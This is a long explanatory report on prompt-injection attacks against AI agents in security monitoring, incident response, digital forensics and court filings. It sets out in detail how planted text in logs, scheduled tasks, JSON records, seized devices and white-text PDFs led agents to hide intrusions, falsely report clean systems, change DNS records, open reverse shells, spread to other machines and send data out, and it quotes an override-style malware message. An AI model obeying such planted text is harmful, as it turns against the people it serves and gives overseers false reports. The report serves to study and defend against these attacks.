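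Shah also ran the planted text through the filters that cloud companies sell to catch injections. Google's filter caught none of the 32 attacks, while Microsoft's and an open-source classifier caught one each. Amazon's does not inspect what tools return, so he could not test it in the same way. The filters caught the same text when he removed the log formatting around it. Timestamps, error codes and service names evidently made the planted instructions look like routine operations, much as everyday office language had disguised Aim Labs' email to Copilot. Google told Shah that its reward programme does not cover such bypasses, "regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is".

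Telling the agents to report their findings and not carry out any repairs worked well. With this instruction, seven of the eight models Shah tested ran the planted command in fewer than 2 per cent of attempts, though Llama still ran it in 30 per cent. An agent that investigates incidents seldom needs to repair anything, so a security team would lose little by using the instruction. However, Shah did not check whether the agents' reports were true.

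### From fake error reports to Ghostjacking

In June 2026, the Israeli startup Tenet Security announced the first of its attacks, which it calls Agentjacking. The target was Sentry, a service that collects error reports from its customers' websites and programs. A website that uses Sentry contains a public key that lets visitors' browsers submit errors automatically, but anyone else can copy the key and submit errors too.

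The Next Web's *Agentjacking* describes an attack in which the attacker submits a fake error with a recommended solution, formatted to look exactly like Sentry's own advice. When a developer later asks a coding agent to fix the outstanding errors, the agent fetches the report through MCP and runs the recommended command on the developer's computer, with all the developer's permissions. The command can collect passwords and access tokens. Tenet claims an 85 per cent success rate in controlled tests on three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

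The agents ran the command even when Tenet had told them to ignore untrusted data. Shah succeeded with a single instruction, but his was easier to follow, because an agent told to run no repairs only has to recognise a repair. Tenet's agents had to work out which data was untrusted, and the fake report looked like advice from Sentry.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports that more than 100 agents acted on the company's planted errors, at organisations ranging from independent developers to a Fortune 500 company. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* (2026) likewise describes AI assistants at more than 100 companies running Tenet's test code. The attack apparently reached agents in daily use, though only Tenet has vouched for this. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with usable keys, which would let an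 attacker submit a fake error, but these organisations may not all have an agent that would read it.

Tenet presented an extension of this work, called Ghostjacking, at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas in August. The main example involves Cloudflare, which filters traffic on its way to customers' websites. The attacker sends a request that Cloudflare's firewall is certain to block, with planted text in place of the browser's name. Cloudflare then logs the blocked request word for word.

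Later, an analyst asks an agent to review the blocked requests. The planted text looks like a security scanner's report of a fault in the company's DNS records, the public directory entries that browsers and mail servers use to find which computers to contact. The agent changes the records to fix the supposed fault, which sends the company's web traffic and incoming email to the attacker, and then tells the analyst that it has resolved the problem. The attacker never gets a request past the firewall. The redirected email would presumably include any messages about the incident.

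The demonstration described in SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* worked because a Cursor agent had permission to read the firewall's logs through one connection and change the domain's settings through another.

Tenet reports that, in its own test, the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to SiliconANGLE's *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents* (2026), Tenet launched a product in June that is meant to stop agents from taking harmful actions, so it profits if companies worry about them. The sample may also have been tiny. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* quotes the result as "9 times out of 10", and if that means literally ten attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56 per cent to nearly 100.

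Even 56 per cent would be far above the zero that Shah measured for the same model four months earlier. The two tests counted different things. Shah counted only commands that matched the planted one word for word, whereas Tenet's attacker needed only the result, however the agent reached it.

The attackers' preparation may matter more. Shah wrote 32 attacks and used the same ones on every model. Tenet says that in one case it had one AI agent write an attack on another, which ran in a separate session. Each refusal revealed what wording the target would accept, and the attacking agent tried again. It is unclear whether Tenet wrote the Cloudflare text this way. Copilot similarly helped Varonis by explaining the setting that made CoSnitch possible. Shah's zero for Sonnet covers only those 32 attacks, and a patient attacker would keep trying others.

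Tenet also attacked agents that read reports from Datadog, a service that monitors customers' programs. Tenet found more than 2,700 Datadog keys on public web pages. An attacker could use these keys to plant a false urgent alert. Claude Code read such an alert, ran the attacker's command and gave away the user's cloud credentials.

Tenet's new attack on Sentry is the most worrying of the three for an investigator. Sentry's own AI agent for analysing errors, Seer, read the fake report and presented the attacker's solution as its own conclusion. A coding agent then asked Sentry about the error, received Seer's analysis and ran the attacker's command. Nothing in the analysis showed that the solution had come from outside. The same could happen in a SOC where one assistant labels alerts and a second uses those labels to write the incident report.

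Estimates of how many companies are at risk differ widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) claims that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable, which is roughly the share that uses Cloudflare or Datadog at all. SC Media reports that Tenet identified at least 48 organisations with a Cloudflare arrangement that might be susceptible, six of them confirmed Fortune 500 companies.

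### How the companies responded

Tenet reported its findings to Sentry, Datadog and Cloudflare in June. Sentry acknowledged the Agentjacking problem but declined to fix its cause, which it called "technically not defensible", according to The Next Web. It added a filter that blocks one piece of attack text, but an attacker could presumably get round the filter by rewording the text.

On Ghostjacking, Tenet told SC Media that the platform companies had fixed what they could before the talk and acknowledge that they cannot close the underlying weakness at their end. Anthropic fixed a flaw that Tenet had found in Claude Desktop, its program for personal computers, but that flaw let a hostile document send data out and did not involve logs.

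The platforms have a reasonable argument, because a firewall log that omitted the attacker's words would be useless to the analyst who has to work out what the attacker tried. Cloudflare also cannot control what else a customer's agent can do. Because that is up to the customer, Shah recommends least privilege. An agent that can only read logs cannot change a DNS record, whatever the logs contain. Some response agents need more permissions than that, including the one in an experiment with Velociraptor, a tool for examining many computers at once.

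Least privilege does not prevent false verdicts. To guard against them, Pandey and Bhujang recommend requiring the assistant to cite the specific field that supports any verdict of "benign", and having a person check before the team drops an alert. The citation reveals the attack to the analyst if the verdict's only support is a browser name containing a supposed administrator's approval of the request.

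## An incident-response agent turned against the network it was examining

After a break-in, incident responders search the hacked computers for the intruder's programs and for anything that would restart them. An intruder who controls a computer can leave text almost anywhere on it, including the places that responders always check. Yusuke Nakajima, who handles security incidents at the IT company NTT DATA, tested what happens when an AI agent does this search. He presented the results at Black Hat Asia 2026, a security conference held in Singapore in April.

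### Malware with a message for its analyst

Nakajima started from two earlier cases. In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a malicious program called Skynet to VirusTotal, a public service that scans suspicious files. According to Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), the program contained a few English sentences telling an AI model to forget its instructions, act as a calculator and reply that it had detected no malware. Analysts had begun connecting language models to the software they use to take malware apart, sometimes with permission to run commands, so whoever wrote Skynet could expect a model to read those sentences.

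The order failed against both OpenAI models that Check Point tested, o3 and GPT-4.1, which carried on with their analysis. The program was also half-finished. For example, it printed the data it collected but did not send it anywhere. Check Point could only guess why the malware's author had included the message. In *AI Evasion*, Check Point claims that this was the first documented malware to use prompt injection against AI detection. It was a real attempt, but there is no known victim. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, blunt orders of this kind never got a malicious log entry labelled benign.

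Nakajima's *The Dark Side of Autonomy* summarises the other case, a demonstration by the security company Sygnia. Sygnia used a script in PowerShell, a Windows scripting language, that downloads the password-stealing tool Mimikatz. The script also contained comments, which a computer skips but a language model reads. They presented the situation as a test in which the model had to write a summary that ignored the obvious signs of Mimikatz. Sygnia reported that this manipulated the AI-written summaries shown to a security team. According to the comments, the analyst would see the summary next to the original log, so an analyst who compared the two could have caught the omission.

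Check Point expected more attempts like Skynet, and criminals have since tried other ways of misleading AI filters. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* describes real phishing emails padded with harmless text, including an entire romance novel, in a font too small for people to see. Sublime Security, which found the emails, did not see the trick work.

### An agent with access to every machine

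The earlier attacks were meant to corrupt a verdict or a summary. Nakajima's agent could also act on the computers it was examining, because it worked through Velociraptor, a tool for examining many computers from one server. Each computer runs a Velociraptor client, and the responder sends it packaged queries, for example to list the running programs. One of these packages runs any command the user enters. *Artifact Security*, part of Velociraptor's documentation, warns that someone could use this package to take over an organisation's whole Windows network by running a malicious command on every machine.

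A public proof of concept, *mcp velociraptor*, connects the tool to language models through MCP. A responder can then ask in plain English what network connections a computer has and whether any of the programs behind them look suspicious. The setup instructions give this connection the administrator role, which has every permission. Nakajima's most damaging attacks also assume administrator access.

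In Nakajima's laboratory, the attacker had already hacked a Windows computer, and Velociraptor also managed a Linux computer. Nakajima ran the demonstrations on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. He chose open-weight models because responders may not want to send confidential evidence to an outside company and sometimes work without an internet connection.

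### Forging the end of a record

Windows can run a program at set times through a scheduled task, which records the program's name and any settings to pass to it. Intruders use these tasks to restart their malware, so a competent responder checks them. Nakajima created a task that appeared to belong to Windows' update system and put the planted text in its settings.

Velociraptor's results reach the model in JSON, a notation that uses brackets and quotation marks to show where each piece of data begins and ends. Nakajima's text began with the marks that normally close a record. It then imitated the start of another record, which contained an instruction made to look as if it came from a security administrator. The model treated this instruction as a separate message, although it was still part of the scheduled task's settings.

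Nakajima attributes this to errors in parsing the JSON. A conventional program would probably not make the same mistake, because JSON treats a bracket inside quotation marks as ordinary text and has a way to mark quotation marks that belong to the data. A language model has only learned how such records usually look. Black Hat's abstract of *The Dark Side of Autonomy* (2026) describes structured data as "previously considered resistant to manipulation". According to the abstract, Nakajima knows of no earlier demonstration of this kind of injection in digital forensics and incident response.

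Nakajima combined forged structure and false authority, the two disguises that worked best in Pandey and Bhujang's log tests. The abstract presents the risk as general to forensic tools that feed their results to autonomous agents, and this part of the attack doesn't seem to depend on Velociraptor.

### Hiding the intruder and blaming a legitimate program

In the simplest demonstration, the analyst asked whether anything on the Windows computer would let the intruder return. The agent read the scheduled tasks, including the planted one, and reported that it had found no threat.

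Nakajima got the same result when the analyst asked about suspicious network traffic. This time he put the text in the headers of a web server's replies, which are technical details sent along with a page, instead of in a scheduled task. The agent found it while gathering more information about the suspicious connection. An attacker could therefore wait for the investigation to reach his own server, and cleaning the hacked computer would not remove the text.

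Adrien Merveille, technical director for France at the security vendor Check Point, describes a real attack with a similar effect in Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*. He says a company had AI agents looking for attacks in its security logs, and intruders used the headers of web requests to tell an agent to stop recording traffic from one address for ten minutes. The agent obeyed, and a later message told it to resume. Merveille does not name the company, so outsiders cannot check his claim.

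An attacker could also make the agent report something harmless as malicious. In another demonstration, it flagged the task that updates Microsoft's Edge browser and invented reasons. Nakajima expects a false lead like this to waste the responders' time or end the investigation early. The false lead could also make the break-in look much larger than it is, because Edge comes with Windows and responders would find the same task on most of the company's other computers.

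### Using the agent to spread and to send data out

To get the agent to run harmful commands, Nakajima split the attack into two steps. In the scheduled task's text, Nakajima asked the agent only to open a note on the hacked computer as part of the investigation. The agent opened the note with Velociraptor's command package, and the note led it to run a program that Nakajima had left on the same computer. The program opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker type commands from elsewhere. Because Velociraptor had started the program, the attacker gained Velociraptor's high privileges on a computer where he might previously have had only an ordinary user's.

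He reports that the model was more likely to detect a prompt injection when asked directly to run the program. The indirect route worked better because each request looked like forensic work and the later instructions arrived in a result the agent had requested. This resembles Adversa AI's explanation of its attack on Grok, in which the model trusted text that appeared as the output of its own code.

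To spread, the agent used Velociraptor to list the other computers it managed, found the Linux machine, and made it download and start another reverse shell. The responders' own tool already had permission to run commands on that machine, so the attacker did not need a password for it or a flaw in its software.

Nakajima also had the agent send confidential data to an attacker-controlled service through a Velociraptor server function that passes material to OpenAI's models for analysis. Running the language model in-house would not have prevented this leak, because the data left through Velociraptor.

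These demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but Nakajima measured only how often the agent hid the intrusion. He doesn't report how often these attacks succeeded or how often the agent blamed the Edge task.

### How often the agent hid the intrusion

Nakajima tested four models with four versions of the analyst's request, running each combination 50 times for a total of 800 trials. Prompt A required an answer in a strict JSON format, while prompts B to D were progressively more casual. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

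| Analyst's request | gpt-oss-120B | qwen3-235B | gemini-2.5-flash-lite | gemini-2.5-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: strict format | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B: concise evaluation | 34% | 100% | 44% | 10% |
| C: brief review | 96% | 100% | 72% | 34% |
| D: casual request | 74% | 98% | 88% | 0% |

The same planted text never worked on qwen3-235B when the request used the strict format, but almost always worked with the other requests. A company that tested its agent only with carefully written prompts could conclude that it was safe, even though a responder's quick question could leave it open to attack. The example requests in *mcp velociraptor* are quick questions like this.

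Nakajima's slides say that the strict format cut the success rate to about 0 per cent on all models, but the table gives 12 per cent for gpt-oss-120B, or six false reports in 50 trials. Even the zeros are somewhat uncertain, because an attack that works 7 per cent of the time could plausibly fail 50 times in a row.

He credits the strict format with leaving the model less room to change its answer or task. But prompt A also set out the steps of the review and listed signs of an intrusion to look for, such as odd file paths. Its sample answer already gave the verdict "suspicious" and included an unusual path among the reasons. A model that copied this sample would seem to resist the attack, but it would also flag a clean computer. The slides include no trials on a clean computer, so I would not attribute the whole improvement to the format. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, which restricted the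 answers without this extra help, false claims of authority often succeeded.

Informality alone does not explain the results either. Three of the four models did better with the casual request than with the brief review, and gemini-2.5-flash fell from 34 per cent back to zero. The casual request asked for one sentence on whether anything looked suspicious, which may have kept that model focused on the question, but Nakajima did not test this.

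### Why a restricted role did not prevent false findings

Nakajima recommends running the agent as an investigator instead of an administrator. According to *Velociraptor's ACL model* (2020), an investigator, unlike an analyst, can start new searches on the computers. Before the server sends out one of the more dangerous packages, it checks whether the user has the required permission. An investigator lacks the permission to run arbitrary commands and cannot use the server function that sent the data out. The model might still follow the planted text, but Velociraptor would block the request.

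This stopped the harmful commands but not the false findings. The agent must read scheduled tasks to investigate, so it also reads the planted text. It then needs no further permission from Velociraptor to write that the computer is clean or that Edge's update task is malicious. Removing its permission to read the tasks would stop the attack, but the agent could no longer look for the intruder there.

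The role is also less restrictive than Nakajima's slides suggest. Velociraptor's documentation tells administrators to give the role only to people they trust, because an investigator has "many escalation paths" to control of the computers, such as copying their stored password data. It is hard to trust an agent with this role if it may follow a stranger's instructions. The documentation also describes the restrictions on individual packages as a best effort to prevent accidents, and advises particular care with outside programs that can start searches.

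An administrator can narrow the agent's access by allowing only an approved list of packages, and by wrapping a dangerous package so that it runs a single fixed command. This would give a hijacked agent fewer ways to do damage, but it would also prevent searches that nobody had thought to approve.

To catch the false findings, Nakajima relies on a person to review the agent's answers. The reviewer uses his checklist to check whether the answer follows the required format, contains suspicious commands or goes beyond the expected scope. A short report that the agent found no threat would pass all three checks. To discover that the report was false, the reviewer would have to look directly at the scheduled tasks, where the planted text is easy to see.

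### One laboratory and four models

All the results come from one laboratory set-up, and the success rates cover one kind of false finding. None of the four models was among the most capable when Nakajima gave his talk, so the percentages do not predict how a frontier model would behave. The results are still relevant to responders who run open-weight models to keep evidence in-house. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a DEF CON conference poster, Salesforce researcher John Seymour lists similar dangers: suppressed detections, decoy investigations and attacker-directed tool use. He adds that an attacker could also prevent the agent from reaching any conclusion.

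There is evidence that planted text can do this to more capable models. To defend against AI agents that break into cloud accounts, the security company Tracebit used decoy passwords containing text designed to trigger a model's safety refusals. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gained full control of the test account in 93 per cent of runs without the text and in none with it. Tracebit is a vendor testing its own defence, and the agents were carrying out attacks, which are already close to what the models' safety training forbids.

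Malware authors have apparently had the same idea. The Indian Express' *What is context bombing* reports that in June 2026 the security company Socket found planted prompts about nuclear and biological weapons that were meant to shut down AI-assisted malware analysis. If this stopped an incident-response agent, the analyst would at least notice and could examine the computer by hand.

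## Instructions planted on a seized device

A suspect can leave text on his own phone or laptop before the police seize it, whereas Nakajima's intruder had to hack a computer first. The suspect may have had years to decide what is on the device, and he wrote much of it himself. An AI assistant that helps to examine the device reads all of this for the investigators he wants to mislead.

### From the device to the report

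A forensic examiner first copies a computer's storage into a file called a disk image, or extracts the data from a phone, and computes a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered the copy. The original goes into safekeeping, and the examiner uses a working copy. Forensic software sorts its contents into categories such as messages, photographs and browsing history. The examiner then looks for material relevant to the case, works out what happened and when, and writes a report. Lawyers and judges rely on that report, and most never look at the device.

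Examiners use AI assistants after they have copied the device's data. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) describes four roles for these assistants. They may only translate the examiner's questions into commands for existing forensic tools, or they may summarise long chat logs, interpret the material (for example by reconstructing a timeline), or act as agents that plan and carry out a whole analysis. The harm a hijacked assistant can do depends mainly on its permissions. An assistant that can only read can at worst give a wrong answer, but one that can also write files or reach the network can affect the examiner's own computer.

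Autopsy, an open-source forensic program, now includes an MCP server that gives an AI assistant read-only access to the open case, according to Autopsy's *MCP (Claude Desktop) Integration*. The user is responsible for knowing where the data goes, and with a default installation of Claude Desktop it goes to Anthropic's servers. Other developers keep the model in the laboratory. For example, *Deep Reasoning and Large Context Windows* (2025) presents Hansken Copilot, a prototype that runs locally. This protects confidentiality, but a local model still processes the suspect's text, including any instructions planted in it.

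Examiners can also work without MCP by pasting material into a chat window or letting an agent read a folder of files directly, as Cyber Triage's *How to Let AI Access Your DFIR and SOC Investigation Data* explains. Such an agent can probably change the files too, so the company recommends keeping a backup and telling the agent in the prompt never to update them. The backup is the better protection, because one of the files could contain an instruction to change them.

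### Anti-forensics and the Cellebrite precedent

Long before examiners used AI, suspects tried to make evidence unavailable or less useful, which is called anti-forensics. A suspect might wipe a drive, encrypt a folder or forge a chat log to give himself an alibi. He can also attack the examiner's software. The makers of the encrypted messaging app Signal gave the best-known demonstration of such an attack.

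The target was Cellebrite, an Israeli company that sells phone extraction tools to police forces around the world. One of its programs, UFED, copies a phone's contents to a Windows computer. Another, Physical Analyzer, turns the copy into messages and photographs that an investigator can browse. To do this, it has to interpret files in the formats of many apps, and whoever controls the phone can change those files.

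Moxie Marlinspike, Signal's founder, examined both programs in *Exploiting vulnerabilities in Cellebrite UFED and Physical Analyzer from an app's perspective* (moxie0, 2021). He reported that Cellebrite had neglected ordinary precautions. Its software included video components from 2012 with none of the hundred or more security updates released since. He found that a specially prepared file in any app on a phone could run a program of the attacker's choice on the examiner's computer when Cellebrite's software scanned the phone. That program could add or remove messages in the report on that phone. It could also alter the reports on every phone the computer had scanned before or would scan later, without changing a timestamp or causing an integrity check to fail.

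Signal's video showed that the attacker's code would run, but the code only displayed a harmless message box. Marlinspike claimed, but did not demonstrate, that such code could also alter reports. He ended by hinting that Signal would soon place some "aesthetically pleasing" files on a small share of its users' phones. In a legal analysis, *I Have a Lot to Say About Signal’s Cellebrite Hack*, Riana Pfefferkorn (2021) guessed that he was bluffing, because hacking police computers and spoiling evidence are crimes.

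Within a week, Cellebrite sent its customers an update that made one method of copying iPhones available only in UFED. The announcement did not confirm that the update addressed the flaw Signal had found, and a customer told Vice that it looked like an attempt to reduce the software's exposure to attack, "not a 'fix'". In *Our Mission Remains Clear*, Cellebrite says it issued a "minor update" within hours, and objects that Signal's test lacked the safeguards of a real laboratory. Cellebrite also told customers that it had found no case of anyone exploiting the flaw, but Pfefferkorn points out that it did not explain how it knew.

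Ramon Rozas, a defence lawyer in Cumberland, Maryland, soon used the disclosure to ask for a new trial so that he could examine the Cellebrite device and its report, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyer seeks new trial based on alleged cybersecurity flaws in phone-cracking product*. Vice reported that the prosecution had relied heavily on Cellebrite evidence. Pfefferkorn, who places the case in West Virginia, expected such motions to fail unless the defence could show that someone had actually corrupted the data. She added that the police could answer any doubt by repeating the extraction with another company's tool, which was unlikely to have the same flaw, and comparing the results.

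That comparison might not always be conclusive. Schneier on Security's *Security Vulnerabilities in Cellebrite* points out that the malicious file could also write forged evidence back to the phone, where a sound tool would then find it.

Breitinger and colleagues put instructions for a language model in the same category as Marlinspike's file, because both attack the examiner's tools. But Marlinspike's file relied on programming errors, which Cellebrite could find and repair. A suspect can write instructions for a language model without relying on such errors or knowing how to program.

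### False claims and planted instructions

Prompt injection research usually deals with hostile text inserted into otherwise trustworthy material. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, for instance, the attacker controlled a few fields of a company's log. On a seized device, the suspect often controlled most of the material, and the examiner has to read it closely.

Breitinger and colleagues distinguish between false claims and instructions that a suspect plants on a device. A false claim, such as a forged chat message or an altered timestamp, can mislead a detective as easily as a model, since both may reason correctly from false evidence. A detective who finds an instruction to leave a certain folder out of the report will want to open that folder, but a model may leave it out.

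If a seized device contains a note that someone has already verified a file as irrelevant, a human reads this as a claim that needs checking, but a model may take it as an instruction to skip the file. The researchers say that nobody can fully predict which way a model will read it.

Filters against prompt injection look for instructions, so they have nothing to detect in a false claim, which contains none. But false claims don't always work. In a 2026 study by S. Thornton, cited by Breitinger and colleagues, planted comments stated that code had already passed an audit, but they did not significantly change the verdicts of eight models reviewing it. In Pandey and Bhujang's log tests, however, a supposed administrator's approval changed many verdicts, so the outcome probably depends on the task and the model.

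A suspect can also keep evidence from reaching the model. He could store more material than fits in the model's context, or exploit software that cuts off long files without warning. The assistant would then summarise only what it received, and the examiner might not learn that anything was missing.

### What the examiner sees and what the model sees

A suspect could save an invoice as a PDF with an added sentence in white type on the white page. An examiner who opens the file would see an ordinary invoice, but forensic software extracts the text without its colour and passes all of it, including the white sentence, to the model. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) describes how litigants have tried the same trick with court filings.

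A person can easily read text inside an image, such as a photographed page, but the software extracts that text only if it performs optical character recognition (OCR). Without OCR, a model that accepts only text never receives the words.

Breitinger and colleagues call such a difference between the software, the examiner and the model a perception gap. The table shows some of their examples for a laboratory where the software has no OCR, the model accepts only text, and the examiner views documents as they appear on screen. "Hidden" means the examiner would miss the item in routine work, and "out of reach" means the software or model cannot process it.

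| Item on the device | Forensic software | Examiner | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text in a file | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| White text on a white PDF page | Visible | Hidden | Visible |
| Location data inside a photo file | Visible | Hidden | Visible if extracted as text |
| Text inside an image | Out of reach | Visible | Out of reach |

The table depends on the set-up. An examiner who reads the text that Autopsy has extracted, instead of the page itself, will see the white sentence. A model that can process images may read the photographed page. It may also read lettering too faint for a person to notice, so an attacker could hide instructions in an image too. Each laboratory therefore has to work out its own gaps, and do so again when it changes its software.

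White text is useful to a suspect because the model reads it but the examiner cannot see it. An examiner who checks the assistant's answer against the page on the screen will find nothing wrong with the page. Many will not check even that much, because people readily trust automated results.

The location data is a different problem, because the examiner could look it up but has little reason to. Coordinates look plausible on their own, and a conflict appears only when someone compares them with the scene in the photograph. A model that receives both could make that comparison for every picture on the device, which no examiner has time to do. But if the model notices a conflict and picks one version without reporting the conflict, the false location can enter the findings without anyone having considered it.

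### Three demonstrations with Autopsy

Breitinger and colleagues tested whether a suspect's text could take over an assistant. They built disk images containing synthetic evidence and planted notes, loaded them into Autopsy, and connected Autopsy to LM Studio, a program that runs open-weight models on an ordinary computer. The reported runs used gemma-4-12b, a small model. The researchers assumed that the suspect expects the police to use an AI agent, and that the examiner reads the agent's answer without studying the underlying data in depth. They did not conceal the notes, so anyone who opened the files could have read them.

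In the first demonstration, the disk contained two photographs of rhinos, which stood in for incriminating pictures. A note, written to look like the output of an automatic picture classifier, labeled the animals as triceratopses and contained an instruction to discard the earlier label. When the examiner asked whether the case contained any pictures classified as rhinos, the model answered no.

The model's answer also cited the note as its basis, so an examiner who read the whole answer would have known to check the note. An examiner also wouldn't believe that someone had photographed a triceratops, but a real suspect would choose a more plausible story. The researchers also tried notes claiming that the pictures were on an exclusion list, or that the examiner had to leave out certain files for legal reasons, but they don't report separate results for these.

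Gemma-4-12b can process images, but it could not check the note against the photographs because Autopsy's MCP server returned every file as text. Only the examiner could see the animals, so this was a perception gap even though the note was not hidden.

For the second demonstration, the researchers gave the agent a tool for writing files in one folder of the examiner's computer. Autopsy's own connection offers no way to save notes, so an examiner could plausibly add such a tool. The planted text said that the disk image was faulty and that the agent had to record this in the working folder before reporting any findings. A suspect cannot know the folder's name, but the agent listed the folders it was allowed to use, searched them, and wrote the false fault report in one of them.

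Such a file could be more useful to a defence lawyer than Signal's blog post was to Rozas. Pfefferkorn expected judges to ask for evidence of corruption in the particular case, and here the examiner's computer would contain a record that the evidence was unreliable. The prosecution could recompute the hash to show that the disk image had not changed since the examiner made it. It would still have to explain how the report got onto the examiner's computer, and the examiner might not be able to do so without a record of the agent's actions.

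The third demonstration required an agent with a tool for fetching web pages. According to the note, the case belonged to a quality assurance programme, and the agent had to register its review at a web address before answering. The agent requested the page, and the request reached a server that Breitinger and colleagues controlled. In a real case, this would alert the suspect or an accomplice that someone was examining the device, perhaps while they could still destroy other records.

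The model considered whether the note might be an attack, then made the request anyway, so relying on the model to notice an attack would not have protected a laboratory. Shah had seen a similar case with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The examiner also had a chance to stop the request. By default, LM Studio asks for approval before each use of a tool, but one click permanently allows all tools. During a long analysis, an examiner has a strong incentive to do this. Autopsy's developers seem to regard Claude Desktop's approval prompts as a nuisance, since their guide calls them a security feature and adds, "There doesn't seem to be anything we can do about it." The guide does not mention that the evidence could contain instructions.

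### Unread notes and larger models

Breitinger and colleagues present each of these results as a single live run, so the results show that the attacks can work but not how often. In wider testing, all three attacks also worked on gemma-4-26b, a larger version of the same model. The rhino note also worked on ministral-3-8B, while the false fault report and the web request worked on qwen3.8-27b and gpt-oss-20b. Results varied with the settings, including whether the model reasoned at length before answering.

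The attack often failed because the model never read the note. An agent that lists a disk's files without opening them cannot follow instructions inside them, and a full Windows disk contains many files. Chang and colleagues found a similar difficulty with search, and a suspect could respond as Aim Labs did, by making the text easy to find. In the first demonstration, the researchers put the word "rhino" in the note's file name. A suspect knows what he has done, so he can guess what the police will look for. He can also save the note in many places.

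When models did read a note, some followed it and some treated it as untrusted. The attacks succeeded less often against larger models. The researchers infer that these attacks work only on models within a narrow range of ability, because a weak model may never reach the note and a strong one may recognize it as an attack. If that is right, better models may resist these attacks, at least for notes as crude as these. But Shah's planted commands often worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, both far more capable than gemma-4-12b, so size alone is not a reliable protection. Breitinger and colleagues have not tested the largest models or any commercial forensic product.

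The wider tests also weaken an argument Pfefferkorn made about Cellebrite. She could expect another company's tool not to share Cellebrite's flaw, but the same kind of note worked on models from several developers. An examiner who doubts an assistant's answer would learn more by checking the files in ordinary forensic software than by asking another model.

### Letting the model see the photographs

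The researchers closed the perception gap in the first demonstration by giving the model a tool that delivered the actual photographs. This remedy worked for only one of the two models they tried. Gemma-4-12b reported that the note contradicted the pictures, but the other model evidently gave the wrong answer even with the photographs available.

It also helps only if the device holds something that disproves the planted text, such as a photograph showing that an animal is a rhinoceros. The device may hold nothing that disproves an invented legal instruction.

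Most of the other remedies they propose limit what the agent can do. Cutting the network connection would have prevented the web request, and confining the writing tool to a small case folder would have limited the damage from the false fault report. Neither would have changed the answer about the rhinos, because the agent needed only read access to give it.

Another way to protect the answer is to give the model less of the suspect's text. *Chances and Challenges of the Model Context Protocol in Digital Forensics* (Hilgert, Jakobs and colleagues, 2025) discusses how much interpretation a forensic tool should leave to the model. Suppose an examiner asks which user groups an account belongs to. A tool could give the model the raw contents of the Windows registry, where the system stores its settings, and leave the model to work out the answer. Or the tool could look up the groups using fixed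 rules that an expert can inspect, and return only the groups.

Hilgert and colleagues recommend the stricter design for analysing evidence because it makes results easier to trace and verify. It should also make injection harder, since a short list of groups leaves little room for a planted paragraph. It would offer much less protection with chat logs and notes, where the examiner wants the assistant to read what the suspect wrote.

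### Studying the product in advance

A suspect can prepare better if he knows what software the police will use. Breitinger and colleagues point out that a company selling a forensic assistant gives all its customers the same system prompt and workflow. Someone who obtains a copy of the assistant can study it without access to an investigation. A suspect who guesses the right product would then know almost as much as someone with inside information. The researchers know of no equivalent in older forms of anti-forensics.

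They mention two obstacles. The suspect's copy of the assistant has to match the version the police eventually run, because the prompts probably change with each release. If he cannot guess which product they will use, his text has to work on several. He also has to plant the text before the police take the device, so he cannot adapt it to anything they do later.

Getting a copy of the forensic software may be the easiest part. Marlinspike obtained a complete Cellebrite kit, saying only that it had fallen off a truck in front of him. Anyone can download Autopsy for free.

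Cellebrite now sells an AI agent called Genesis. According to Cellebrite, more than 800 users in 300 agencies tried it on active cases before its general release in June 2026. Investigators upload phone extractions, disk images and other files, and ask questions about them in plain language. Cellebrite says they can trace every finding back to its source. If Genesis repeated a false claim, tracing it could lead an investigator to the file that contained it. Tracing would help less if Genesis left out a photograph, because there would be no finding to trace.

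These are a vendor's claims, and Breitinger and colleagues' results do not show whether Genesis would follow a planted note. A suspect with a copy of Genesis could test this himself. He could have one AI agent refine the note against another, as Tenet did, and then save the version that worked to his phone.

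## Hidden text in court filings

Litigants have hidden instructions for AI assistants in real court filings, whereas Breitinger and colleagues planted their notes for an experiment. The litigants type the instructions in white on a white page, so an AI can read text that a person can't see, the same perception gap as with the invoice on a seized computer. In 2026, a Brazilian court and an American court each punished people for doing this, though there is no sign that any AI system obeyed the instructions.

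### A labour claim in Parauapebas

A farm machinery driver sued his employer in the labour court of Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, for overtime and other payments. His petition contained an instruction in white type for any AI system reading it to contest the petition only superficially and leave the documents unchallenged, regardless of its other instructions. On 12 May 2026, the judge awarded the worker part of his claim, but held his two lawyers responsible for the hidden text and fined them a tenth of the claim's value, about 84,250 reais. The fullest account of the judgment is *Quando a petição vira armadilha* by Sagin, who chairs the AI commission of the Mato Grosso state bar association.

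The line was probably meant for an AI assistant used by the employer's lawyers, since contesting a petition is the defendant's job. According to O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA*, the two lawyers who used it later denied trying to manipulate the judge and said they had wanted to protect their client from AI, which roughly matches this reading. The judge thought the line could also have spoiled a draft judgment if the court had used AI to write one.

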